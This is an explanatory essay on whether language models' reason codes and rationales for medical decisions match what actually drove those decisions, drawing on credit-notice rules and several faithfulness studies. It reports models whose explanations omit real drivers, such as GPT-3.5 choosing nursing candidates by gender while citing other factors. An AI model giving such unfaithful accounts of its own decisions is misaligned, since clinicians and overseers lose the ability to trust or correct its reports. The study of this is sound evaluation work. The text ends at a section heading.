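# Reason codes in medical decisions by language models: whether the stated reason matches what drove the decision, and what framing does to it

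## What a reason code is and how a language model produces one

A reason code is a short label from a fixed list that gives the reason for a decision. US lenders put reason codes on letters refusing credit, and health insurers put them on claims they refuse to pay. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also produce them. A hospital or researcher can instruct a model to read a patient's case, recommend for or against a treatment, and attach a code such as SEVERITY or EXPECTED_BENEFIT. They may also ask for a rationale, a free-text justification that is usually about a sentence long. "Stated reason" covers both the code and the rationale.

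How far anyone can rely on a stated reason depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it names what drove the decision. A reason can be convincing without being faithful. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models in the journal eLife, distinguishes the outcome of reasoning (the conclusion) from reasoning behaviour (the flow of logic that led there), and criticises most work on medical models for considering only the outcome. It also predicts that models which give their reasoning will help clinicians resolve disagreements between machine and expert, but this requires the stated reasoning to be what produced the answer.

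### Refused credit and refused claims

Congress wanted borrowers who were refused credit to get useful reasons. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published in Consumer Compliance Outlook, opens with a passage from the legislative history of the Act's 1976 amendments. According to that passage, applicants benefit from learning that the problem was a short residence in the area, a recent change of job or too much existing debt, but it does not help them much to hear only that they fell short of the lender's standards.

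Regulation B, which implements the Act, therefore requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the application failed its internal policies or that the applicant's score was too low, according to a passage of the regulation quoted by a contributor to the BankersOnline forum thread *reg b adverse action*.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues the regulation, sets the standard of accuracy in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses on the basis of a credit score may disclose only factors that the score contains, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If it refuses an applicant because of the age of her car, it must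 say so, even if she cannot see what that has to do with repaying. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against her. The commentary sets no number of reasons, though it treats more than four as unlikely to help.

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for the lender to tick. According to Appendix C to the regulation, as reproduced on the reference site CustomsMobile, a lender that used factors not on the list does not satisfy the rule by ticking the nearest reason. A lender whose usual reasons are missing from the form should add them.

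The CFPB applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. When it announced the first, in 2022, it told lenders that they owe applicants specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. The second, CFPB (2023), addressed whether lenders using AI may rely on the sample checklist when its reasons do not fit. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) summarizes the answer as "in many circumstances, no".

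The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The accuracy standard still applies because the regulation and its commentary do not depend on the circulars. The bureau has since amended Regulation B itself, effective July 21, 2026, but none of the three principal changes listed in a law firm's summary, Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), affects the duty to give reasons. Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) describes a new circular, numbered 2026-03 and dated May 5, 2026, with much the same content as the 2022 circular. The CFPB's *Recent updates* does not list it, although that list may omit circulars, and the number could be a mistake for 2022-03.

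When a US health insurer refuses or reduces a payment, its notice to the doctor or hospital includes a claim adjustment reason code from a national list. One code means that the claim arrived after the deadline, which anyone can check by comparing dates. Another means that the insurer does not consider the service medically necessary. The code alone does not show which facts about the patient that judgment was based on.

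### A code computed from a score

Credit scoring is the easy case, because the lender can calculate the reason. In the simplest systems, each factor earns the applicant points, and the lender refuses anyone whose total is below the pass mark. The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Here is an invented applicant facing a pass mark of 200.

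| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 45 | 70 | 25 | 72 | 27 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 60 | 20 | 75 | 35 |
| Debt relative to income | 70 | 75 | 5 | 80 | 10 |
| Total | 155 | 205 | 50 | 227 | 72 |

The shortfalls add up exactly to the gap between the totals, so the reasons account for the whole difference. But the top reason depends on the comparison group, which the code leaves unstated. It is payment history when the applicant is compared with people who just passed, and time in the current job when the comparison is with all applicants. Both are true of the formula, so even with computed codes, two honest lenders using the same scorecard could put different reasons first. Neither could invent a reason without risking detection, because anyone with the scorecard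 can redo the sum.

When a loan officer decides by judgment, there is no score to recalculate, so the commentary requires reasons that relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. When a lender combines the two methods, the reasons must come from the one that led to the refusal. For example, if an applicant passes the scoring stage but an officer then turns her down, the letter must give the factors the officer reviewed, even if the score included the same ones.

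### A code written as text

A language model produces a code without consulting a scorecard. An invented case, which later sections also use, illustrates how. A 74-year-old woman with heart failure arrives at an emergency department short of breath, with fluid on her lungs and low blood oxygen. The doctor refers her for a monitored bed, where staff can watch her heart rhythm around the clock. One such bed is free, and two other patients may need it tonight. The woman wants full treatment. Of every 100 patients like her, 90 are alive after 30 days if they get a monitored bed and 80 if they go to an ordinary ward.

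The hospital's software sends her record to a language model and asks for three things: a decision, ADMIT or DECLINE; one reason code; and a one-sentence rationale. These are the codes:

- SEVERITY: how ill the patient is
- EXPECTED_BENEFIT: how much the bed would improve the patient's prospects
- PATIENT_PREFERENCE: what the patient wants
- SAFETY_RISK: a danger to the patient from the move or the treatment
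- CAPACITY: how many beds are free and who else needs them

The software first combines the instructions, the list of codes and the patient's record into a single text called a prompt. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a large network of numerical weights, uses these tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks the most probable token if a setting called temperature is 0, and at higher temperatures it draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

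The model generates the reason code in the same loop as the rest of its output. EXPECTED_BENEFIT may take several tokens to write, but the first token largely determines which of the five codes it will be. The network assigns a high probability to SEVERITY because its training makes SEVERITY a likely continuation of this text. The procedure never subtracts this patient's points from an average. Whatever made ADMIT likely may also have made SEVERITY likely, in which case the code is informative, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

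Software that stores the answer in a database needs the fields in a predictable format, so developers use structured output. The format is usually JSON, which is plain text in which each value follows the name of its field. The developer can ask for JSON in the prompt. The software can also enforce the format by blocking, at each step, every token that would break it, so that the code field can only contain one of the five codes.

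Accepting only listed codes can prevent the model from reporting the driver, which is the feature of the input that changes the decision when someone changes it. The list has no code for age, for example, so if the patient's age drove the decision, every code the software accepts will miss the driver. A lender whose checklist lacked the actual reason ought to add it. The software also accepts only one code, so if severity and expected benefit both weighed heavily, the model has to leave one out. The credit standard would not allow a lender to omit a principal reason.

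Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, used a format of this kind to study advice in healthcare, finance, careers and law. They gave 2,880 prompts to each of seven models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-VL-235B, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt asked for JSON with a recommendation (yes, no or uncertain), then scores from 1 to 5 for risk, actionability and confidence, and finally a brief explanation in a field named "reasoning". Of 20,111 recorded responses, 20,079 were valid, meaning that the recommendation was one of the three permitted words, the scores were whole numbers in range and the explanation was present. The study tested whether the advice held steady, but not whether the explanations were true. A hospital that checks only the format of its model's answers would not find out whether its reason codes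 are true either.

### Which field comes first

In the format that Zhang and colleagues used, the explanation comes after the recommendation and all three scores. The order matters because the network computes each token from all the text before it. With the decision first, the probability of getting a particular decision and code together is

P(decision | prompt) × P(code | prompt, decision)

and with the code first it is

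P(code | prompt) × P(decision | prompt, code)

where the bar means "given".

In the bed case, suppose the model writes the decision first, at a temperature above 0, and the network gives ADMIT a probability of 0.7 and DECLINE 0.3 (all numbers here are invented). If the draw produces ADMIT, the most likely code is SEVERITY, at 0.6. If it produces DECLINE, the most likely code is CAPACITY, at 0.8. The hospital could send the identical record twice and get an admission on grounds of severity and a refusal on grounds of capacity, even though neither the patient's illness nor the ward's occupancy had changed. The answers would differ because of a random draw, which no reason code covers. Each code fits its decision because the decision was already in the text when the network computed the code.

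A reason code written after the decision cannot have influenced it, but the code can still be accurate, just as people sometimes correctly explain a decision after making it. The model generates both the decision and the code from the same record, and it can reuse intermediate results it has already computed. The features that raised the probability of ADMIT to 0.7 may also be the ones that make SEVERITY the likely code.

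If the fields are reversed, the model writes the code before the decision, so the code can affect the decision. The probability of ADMIT might be 0.9 after SEVERITY and 0.2 after CAPACITY. Neither order guarantees a faithful code, though many developers would choose this one because it looks like the proper order for giving reasons. The record already makes admission likely, and SEVERITY may be a likely first word because it fits the ADMIT that usually follows such records. The network also computes the decision from everything else in the prompt, including the patient's age, and may give the code very little weight. Experiments are needed to find out how much weight real models give it.

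The order can also affect the decisions. In probability theory, the two products above are equal because they split the same joint probability in different ways, so a perfectly consistent network would return the same mix of answers in either format. Real networks compute the parts separately, from different texts, and nothing ensures that the two products match. A hospital that swapped the two fields to tidy up its database might therefore admit a different number of patients.

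Many newer models complicate this by writing out their working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Qwen3-VL-235B did so in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who accepted its JSON only where a complete answer followed the working. Both fields then come after text that may already contain the decision and the case for it, so even when a developer puts the code field first, the model may have written its decision before the code. The working is also generated token by token, and *Critique of impure reason* notes that its intermediate steps can be wrong.

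### The same patient in two wordings

The hospital's record gives her a 90 in 100 chance of being alive at 30 days with a monitored bed and an 80 in 100 chance on an ordinary ward. It could also have given her chance of dying in that time, which is 10 in 100 with the bed and 20 in 100 without it. Each version is a frame, a way of presenting the case that doesn't change the facts relevant to the decision. Zhang and colleagues wrote their prompts this way. One version gave a treatment a 60% chance of a positive health outcome, and the other gave it a 40% chance of not leading to that outcome.

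The facts are the same, but they do not sound the same. The bed saves ten patients in every hundred either way. In the survival wording that is a rise of one eighth, from 80 to 90, while in the mortality wording the bed cuts deaths in half. Suppose the model returns these answers, again invented:

| Wording | Decision | Code | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | ADMIT | EXPECTED_BENEFIT | A monitored bed improves this patient's chance of surviving the next 30 days. |
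| Mortality | ADMIT | SEVERITY | This patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. |

The patient gets the bed both times, and a doctor would probably accept either reason code. This one pair of answers is consistent with three explanations for the change in code. The talk of death may have made the severity of her illness count for more, so that over many patients the model would now admit different people. In that case the decision rule has changed, meaning the pattern by which decisions depend on the features of cases. Alternatively, the model may still admit the same people, with only the label changing to match the prompt's vocabulary. Or the wording may have had no effect, and the code would have changed even if the software had sent the survival version twice.

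## What makes a stated reason faithful to a decision

A doctor would accept either SEVERITY or EXPECTED_BENEFIT as the reason for giving the woman with heart failure a monitored bed. The doctor's approval shows only that both are plausible, meaning that a reader finds them convincing. Whether either is faithful depends on what produced the decision, which the doctor can't see from the reason code.

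### Convincing reasons

Suppose a patient's record names the head of cardiology as the referring doctor, and the model would have declined to admit her if a junior doctor had referred her. The model returns the decision ADMIT and the reason code SEVERITY, with a sentence about low blood oxygen. This reason is plausible but unfaithful, because it omits the referring doctor's seniority, which changed the decision. A rationale that cited the head of cardiology would have been faithful, even though hospital staff would not have considered it a good reason to admit her.

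In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize NLP researchers for confusing plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because she would have no reason to doubt it. They also argue that researchers should not measure faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

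Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, measured the two properties separately in medicine. Hospitals assign diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases to each patient's discharge summary. The code is the decision, and the rationale is the text in the summary that supports it. The study tested three specialised coding models, CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD, and took the words each model weighted most heavily as its rationale. To test faithfulness, the researchers deleted those words, or deleted everything else, and ran the model again. When PLM-ICD had only 200 tokens to work from, its precision fell by about 10% on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set.

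The researchers measured plausibility by scoring how well each rationale overlapped with the supporting passages that medical professionals had marked in 150 summaries. On one of these scores, which runs from 0 to 100, the three coding models got between 6.5 and 8.8, while Gemini 2-Flash, a general language model, got 37.3.

Li and colleagues gave Gemini a diagnosis code and asked it to find text that supported the code. They did not test its rationales for faithfulness, and Gemini had made no decision to test them against. Adding human-annotated examples to the prompt raised its score for the high blood pressure code from 32.2 to 66.4, but this meant only that Gemini had become better at picking the passages that the professionals picked.

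### Correct, repeatable and predictive reasons

A stated reason can be faithful to a decision and still be medically wrong. Suppose a model refuses a woman a monitored bed and writes that patients with heart failure gain nothing from monitoring, though the survival figures in her record contradict this. If changing her diagnosis to pneumonia makes the model admit her, then heart failure did drive the refusal, as stated. Jacovi and Goldberg reject comparison with correct answers as a test of faithfulness because users need explanations of wrong outputs as much as right ones. The hospital would learn more from this reason than from a medically sound one that left the model's mistake hidden.

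A model can give the same reason every time without that reason being faithful. At temperature 0, it may return SEVERITY whenever the software resubmits a patient's record, but it would also do that if it attached SEVERITY to every admission regardless of what drove the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common assumption that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. They consider this assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a proof would require checking a vast number of inputs. But if the format allows only one code, even differing codes don't disprove faithfulness, because the model could alternate between SEVERITY and EXPECTED_BENEFIT when both drove the admission.

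A stated reason may also help a reader predict the model's decisions without being faithful. Suppose a model admits patients because they arrived by ambulance, but gives SEVERITY as the reason. Most very ill patients come by ambulance, so a doctor who sees that code and expects the model to admit the very ill will usually be right, but she will be wrong about very ill patients who walk in.

Researchers call this kind of predictability simulatability, and some count it as faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes it as a special case in which the predictor is a person or a language model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that when models predicted another model's behaviour, explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that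 were wrong without them. This is good evidence that explanations carry information about how a model decides, but weaker evidence that they name what drove the decision, because SEVERITY also carries information in the ambulance example.

An explanation can help users with a task without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because they would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlighted words played no part in producing those answers.

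### Following the evidence in the prompt

Some medical researchers instead use "faithfulness" to mean how closely a model follows the evidence in its prompt. A model could be given the woman's record along with a summary of a trial in which monitored beds saved lives. If it ignores the trial and admits her because of her low oxygen, SEVERITY is faithful to the decision even though the model did not follow the evidence. If it admits her because of the trial but still writes SEVERITY, it has followed the evidence, but the code is unfaithful.

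Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, studied this other sense with the MedCounterFact dataset. They started with 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another, each with reports of real clinical trials. They then replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. They put the resulting 809 questions to nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. Their main measure, the evidence adherence rate, is the share of answers that match the expert conclusion about the original treatment.

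When the prompt contained the altered trials, the models mostly answered as if the treatment were real. One model set out to subtract the standard treatment's percentage from that of the "ladder" arm. Even when the prompt asked for scepticism, swapping in the altered treatments raised the share of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points for every model.

A rationale that cites those absurd trials could still be faithful to the decision. The models answered "uncertain" more often when the researchers left the trials out, so the trials did influence the answers. Mo and colleagues asked whether models should trust such evidence, which is a question about safety rather than faithfulness.

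### A causal definition

The definition used from here on relies on what happens to the decision when one fact changes. Let *x* be the woman's record and *x′* the same record with a single feature changed. The effect of that feature on her admission is

effect = P(ADMIT | *x*) − P(ADMIT | *x′*)

A positive effect means the feature made admission more likely. For a refusal, the same formula applies with DECLINE in place of ADMIT. A reason code is weakly faithful if the feature it names has a real effect in favour of the decision. It is strictly faithful if, in addition, no other feature has a larger effect in that direction.

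In the invented case, the model admits the woman with a probability of 0.70. Suppose that someone edits her record one feature at a time, with these results:

| Feature | In the record | Changed to | P(ADMIT) after the change | Effect on admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Low oxygen, fluid on the lungs | Normal oxygen, clear lungs | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| Expected benefit | 90 survive with the bed, 80 without | 81 with, 80 without | 0.60 | +0.10 |
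| Patient's preference | Wants full treatment | Would accept an ordinary ward | 0.70 | 0 |
| Capacity | Two others may need the bed | Nobody else needs it | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| Age | 74 | 44 | 0.90 | −0.20 |

If the model returns ADMIT, SEVERITY is faithful in the strict sense and EXPECTED_BENEFIT only in the weak sense. PATIENT_PREFERENCE is unfaithful, though it would look reasonable in the notes. CAPACITY affected the decision, but it counted against admission, so it cannot be a reason to admit.

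These verdicts depend on the size of each edit. If the editor had changed the woman's oxygen from low to only slightly low, severity might have ranked below expected benefit. The credit scorecard had the same problem, since the top reason for a refusal changed with the comparison group.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, work with a more general version of the definition, designed for multiple-choice questions. A feature, which they call a concept, has a causal effect equal to

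CE = average over *c′* of D<sub>KL</sub>( P(answer | concept changed to *c′*) ‖ P(answer | original question) )

where *c′* runs through the alternative values of the concept. D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. It does not record which way the answers moved. In the table above it would be about 0.19 for severity and 0.12 for age, even though one favoured the admission and the other counted against it.

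The researchers then computed how often the model's explanations cited each concept, and defined faithfulness on a question as the correlation between the citation rates and the causal effects. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly. For 30 questions from medical licensing exams, they estimated average scores of 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models are now old, and the margins of error were wide (for Claude, 0.01 to 0.59). In this experiment, the researchers deleted clinical facts instead of altering them because they couldn't say how much a small change should matter, for instance in a measure of heart function.

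Jacovi and Goldberg had called for a graded score of this kind. They doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, since an explanation simplifies the process it describes and must diverge from it on some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input. A hospital might then find that it can rely on its reason codes for heart failure but not for sepsis.

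### Leaving out a driver and naming a non-driver

A stated reason is unfaithful if it omits a feature that drove the decision or cites one that did not. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests for both errors by inserting a detail into the prompt and recording whether the decision changes (influence) and whether the explanation cites the detail (mention). It defines the explanation as faithful if both happen or neither does.

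Both errors matter for reason codes, but some omission is unavoidable when the format has room for only one code. The strict sense therefore requires only that the code name the feature with the largest effect. For the woman's admission, PATIENT_PREFERENCE would fail even the weak sense, while EXPECTED_BENEFIT would meet the weak sense but fail the strict one because it leaves out the feature with the largest effect.

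Matton and colleagues found something close to the second failure in an exam question about the best long-term management for a 19-year-old woman with anorexia, who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused fluids and meals in hospital. The fact with the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer was that she arrived alert and oriented (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. All of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and 96% cited her refusal of treatment, which had an effect of 0.10. An auditor who checked only whether the cited facts had some effect might have passed these explanations. The example illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is, because it is a single question with a very uncertain overall score.

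A free-text rationale can also mislead by seeming complete. In a hiring example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 preferred a woman to a man for a nursing job in 74 of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. No explanation in either version mentioned gender, so a reader would reasonably have assumed that gender had played no part.

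### Cases that strain the definition

The definition fails when two features are each enough on their own. Suppose the model admits every patient with low oxygen, and also every patient whose chance of survival the bed would raise by ten points. The woman qualifies on both counts, so she still gets the bed if someone changes only her oxygen or only her expected benefit. Each feature then has an effect of zero, and the definition rejects both SEVERITY and EXPECTED_BENEFIT, which can't be right. The remedy is to change both features together, confirm that the decision flips, and then test each feature with the other removed.

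Sometimes one feature stands in for another. For example, the model might decline the bed and return SAFETY_RISK, with a rationale about the danger of moving a frail patient, when the record gives her age but doesn't mention frailty. If the model admits her when her age is changed to 44, then age drove the decision, and frailty at best explains why age mattered. A further edit could test that explanation. If the software adds that she walks five miles a day and the model still declines, frailty looks like a pretext. US credit rules treat the age of an applicant's car similarly.

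Features can also be too closely linked to change one at a time. The severity row in the table above has this flaw. If only the patient's symptoms change, to normal oxygen and clear lungs, the record still gives her a 20 in 100 chance of dying on an ordinary ward, which makes no medical sense. Changing the survival figures as well mixes severity with expected benefit. Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change independently, but report cases where this failed. In a question about a heart attack, the model used to identify concepts listed the same chest pain, sweating and nausea twice, once as the patient's symptoms and once as the reason for the visit. They suggest changing several concepts at once in future work.

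The list has no code for age, which matters if the random draw produces DECLINE. In the table above, the two other patients added 0.15 to the probability of refusal and the woman's age added 0.20. CAPACITY is then faithful in the weak sense, but no code on the list is faithful in the strict sense, however good the model is.

### A code broad enough for opposite decisions

A model can give the code EXPECTED_BENEFIT when it admits a patient because the bed would help a great deal, or when it refuses one because the bed would help too little. The code may match the real reason in both cases and still give the reader almost no information about how the model decides.

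*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) gives an example from outside patient care. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 played professionals about to launch an AI system, such as a hospital's emergency triage assistant. They could inspect safety evidence first or skip it. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and inspecting deducted up to 60 points in the ordinary conditions. When a safety report was directly available, Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs and o3 in 48.3%. Yet 92–100% of the rationales for inspecting and 99–100% of those for skipping carried the same label, "expected value".

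The models that made the decisions each wrote a rationale of three to five sentences, and a separate model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, assigned these labels by checking each rationale against a list of criteria and stopping at the first match. For decisions to inspect, "expected value" came first on the list and applied to any explicit comparison, so a rationale that made one and also invoked a professional duty would never get the duty label. For decisions to skip, "expected value" came last, after two narrower labels. Every prompt also supplied points and probabilities, which encourage comparison. Tafveez acknowledges that "expected value" dominates partly because of the coding rule.

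Two human annotators classified 90 of the rationales by the same procedure and agreed with Gemini on 94.4% and 92.2% of them. One label was so common that chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly 80 to 85%, which makes these rates less impressive. The check also could not reveal a bias in the rules, because the annotators applied the same rules as Gemini.

The study then changed one feature at a time in selected cases, which revealed differences that the label had hidden. Removing the cost of inspection turned 91–100% of the selected skips into inspections, and the models nearly always mentioned it. Describing vague background records as a possible named report turned 48–80% of skips into inspections, depending on the model, but only 20–68% of the new rationales acknowledged the change. That edit also required some rewording of the probability and severity statements. Sonnet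 4.6 made the opposite error when Tafveez raised the stated probability of a problem to 70%. It mentioned the increase in 92–97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. The cases were chosen because a change might matter, so these rates don't show how often each feature drives decisions in general.

A hospital could make its own code more informative by splitting it, for example into BENEFIT_LARGE and BENEFIT_TOO_SMALL. Each would then fit only one decision, and the hospital could check whether the model switches between them at a sensible point.

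### Whether a model has reasons at all

Some would object that a network multiplies numbers and so has no reasons to report, whereas a doctor's reason is something she took into account. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues similarly that models' self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit them.

The causal definition requires only that the decision depend on the record in some regular way, which anyone can observe from outside without any introspection by the decision-maker. A credit scorecard can't introspect, but a lender can still truthfully report that a short time in the job lowered the applicant's score. Matton and colleagues use only samples of a model's answers and assume no access to its internals.

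*From Plausible to Actionable* raises a more practical objection, that asking for an explanation can change the decision. Even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model less accurate. The hospital can handle the first problem by asking for a code in every version of the prompt, so that it tests the decision it actually uses. The second problem is harder because changing a medical fact in the prompt also changes the wording, and part of the fact's apparent effect may come from the new wording. A tester has to measure that part separately.

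The definition also doesn't cover how the network gets from record to decision. If two networks gave identical answers to every possible record through quite different computations, the same code would be equally faithful for both. Someone studying the networks themselves would want to tell them apart, but a hospital wouldn't need to do so to find out whether the model would have admitted the woman at 44.

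## Testing a reason by changing the facts of the case

Under the causal definition, the hospital can test a stated reason by editing the patient's record and checking whether the decision changes. Researchers call this a counterfactual test. The hospital can change a fact that appears in the reason or one that doesn't. It can also add a detail, called a cue, and check whether the decision changes and whether the cue appears in the reason.

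### How often the answer changes by itself

Because of the random draw, two runs of the same record can produce different decisions. For the woman with heart failure, whom the model admits with a probability of 0.70, the chance of getting one ADMIT and one DECLINE is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. This is the noise floor, the rate at which the decision differs between two runs of the same prompt.

The next table shows how often one run on the edited record would disagree with one run on the original, using the invented edits from the previous section.

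| Edit | P(ADMIT) after the edit | Effect of the original fact on admission | Chance that the two decisions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | – | 0.42 |
| Normal oxygen, clear lungs | 0.40 | +0.30 | 0.54 |
| Bed saves 1 in 100 instead of 10 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.46 |
| Would accept an ordinary ward | 0.70 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Age 44 instead of 74 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.34 |

Counting changed decisions gives a badly wrong estimate of how much these facts matter. The patient's preference has no effect, yet the decision differs 42% of the time when it is edited, because the model's answers vary between runs anyway. Her age has a large effect, but editing it changes the decision less often than rerunning the unedited case does, because the model answers the edited case more consistently.

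The hospital can address this by running each version many times and comparing the shares of admissions. With 50 runs of each, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.095. The effect of severity is three times that, which is large enough to detect. The effect of expected benefit is only about one standard error, and the hospital would need about 180 runs of each version for it to equal two.

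Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the noise in a model's answers. *Agents Catching Agents* (2026) describes tests at that setting that added marks irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as a watermark or a corner tag, to 35 X-rays from a National Institutes of Health collection. Depending on the mark, 20% to 34% of the model's yes-or-no readings changed, but the noise floor, the share that changed with no mark added, was 23%. Only the watermark exceeded it, by 11 percentage points, or about four X-rays. In a larger set of 834 X-rays, the share of readings that changed was within 3 points of a 17% noise floor for every mark.

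### Removing a fact that the reason cites

If the model gives SEVERITY as its reason for admitting a patient, the hospital can delete the low oxygen and the fluid on the lungs from the record, or replace them with normal findings. If severity drove the decision, the model should then admit less often. When a rationale cites several facts, the tester removes them one at a time and scores the rationale by the share of removals that change the decision.

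Neither kind of edit isolates the effect of the oxygen reading. A record with no reading is strange for a breathless patient, and the model may take the gap to mean that nobody was worried. A normal reading looks more natural, but the record still contains a request for a monitored bed, which itself suggests that she is very ill.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a removal test of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave its answer with up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to include an exact quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with REDACTED and asked again. Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer.

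A faithful model could also produce that figure. In the researchers' printed example, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and microbes trapped inside his white blood cells. The right answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The test removes "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentions his hospital stays for bacterial infections. Even if that sentence had been removed too, his hair and the microbes in his white blood cells would have pointed to the same answer. A model that used all of these clues would keep its answer when any one of them was removed.

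Afolabi and colleagues also found that 5% to 11% of removals spoiled the answer when a model had first got the question right, while 14% to 31% corrected it when the model had first got it wrong. They take this imbalance as likely, though not conclusive, evidence that the models made up their reasons afterwards. On the causal definition, the corrections support the explanations instead. If the answer becomes right once a quoted fact is removed, that fact was helping to drive the wrong answer, and the explanation was correct to cite it. The corrections also come from very few questions, since the models initially got only 8, 14 and 11 wrong. None of the scores subtracts a noise floor, and a model that is unsure of a wrong answer may well change it on a rerun.

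### Whether accurate, consistent models explain themselves worse

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) applied a similar test to six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the key clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers then deleted mentions of one concept at a time. The answer changed for 23.3% of the cited concepts.

The paper argues that accuracy, consistency and consensus are all misleading signs of faithfulness. Removals changed the answer about 21% of the time when the model had been right and 40% when it had been wrong. The more consistently a model answered a question over ten runs, the less often removals changed its answer (correlation −0.47). Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared an average of only 8.8% of the concepts they cited.

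The noise floor could account for part of this. The ten runs used a temperature of 0.7, at which a model sometimes departs from its usual answer without any edit. If the removal runs used the same temperature, some of the changes they produced were just such departures. The consistency figures that Bolla and colleagues report make it possible to set the two rates side by side:

| Model | Removals that changed the answer | Unedited runs that departed from the usual answer |
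|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% |

OpenBioLLM's score could be almost entirely noise, but MedGemma's could not. Noise makes an erratic model look faithful, because its answers change no matter what the tester deletes. This would produce some of the score's negative correlation with consistency. If models change their answers most often on the questions they get wrong, it would also produce some of the gap between right and wrong answers.

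The study's worked example has this weakness. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts in a case about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, including DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. The printed case names neither, so there was little or nothing to delete. The researchers still counted both as causal because the answer changed.

Redundant clues probably matter here too, because an easy exam question tends to have several findings that suggest the same diagnosis. Models therefore get it right, and deleting any one finding makes no difference. MiniMax's answers changed after 3.5% of removals on easy questions and 38% on the 23 hard ones. A model that weighed all the evidence properly would show this pattern, though Bolla and colleagues suspect that models take shortcuts on easy questions.

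Two runs of the same model shared only 3% to 14% of their cited concepts. Different models shared 8.8%, which is within that range, so the measure may reflect changes of wording as much as differences in reasoning. A correct answer can still come with a false reason, even when the model repeats the answer ten times and a second model gives the same one. These numbers don't establish that accurate and consistent models give false reasons more often.

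### Changing a fact that the reason leaves out

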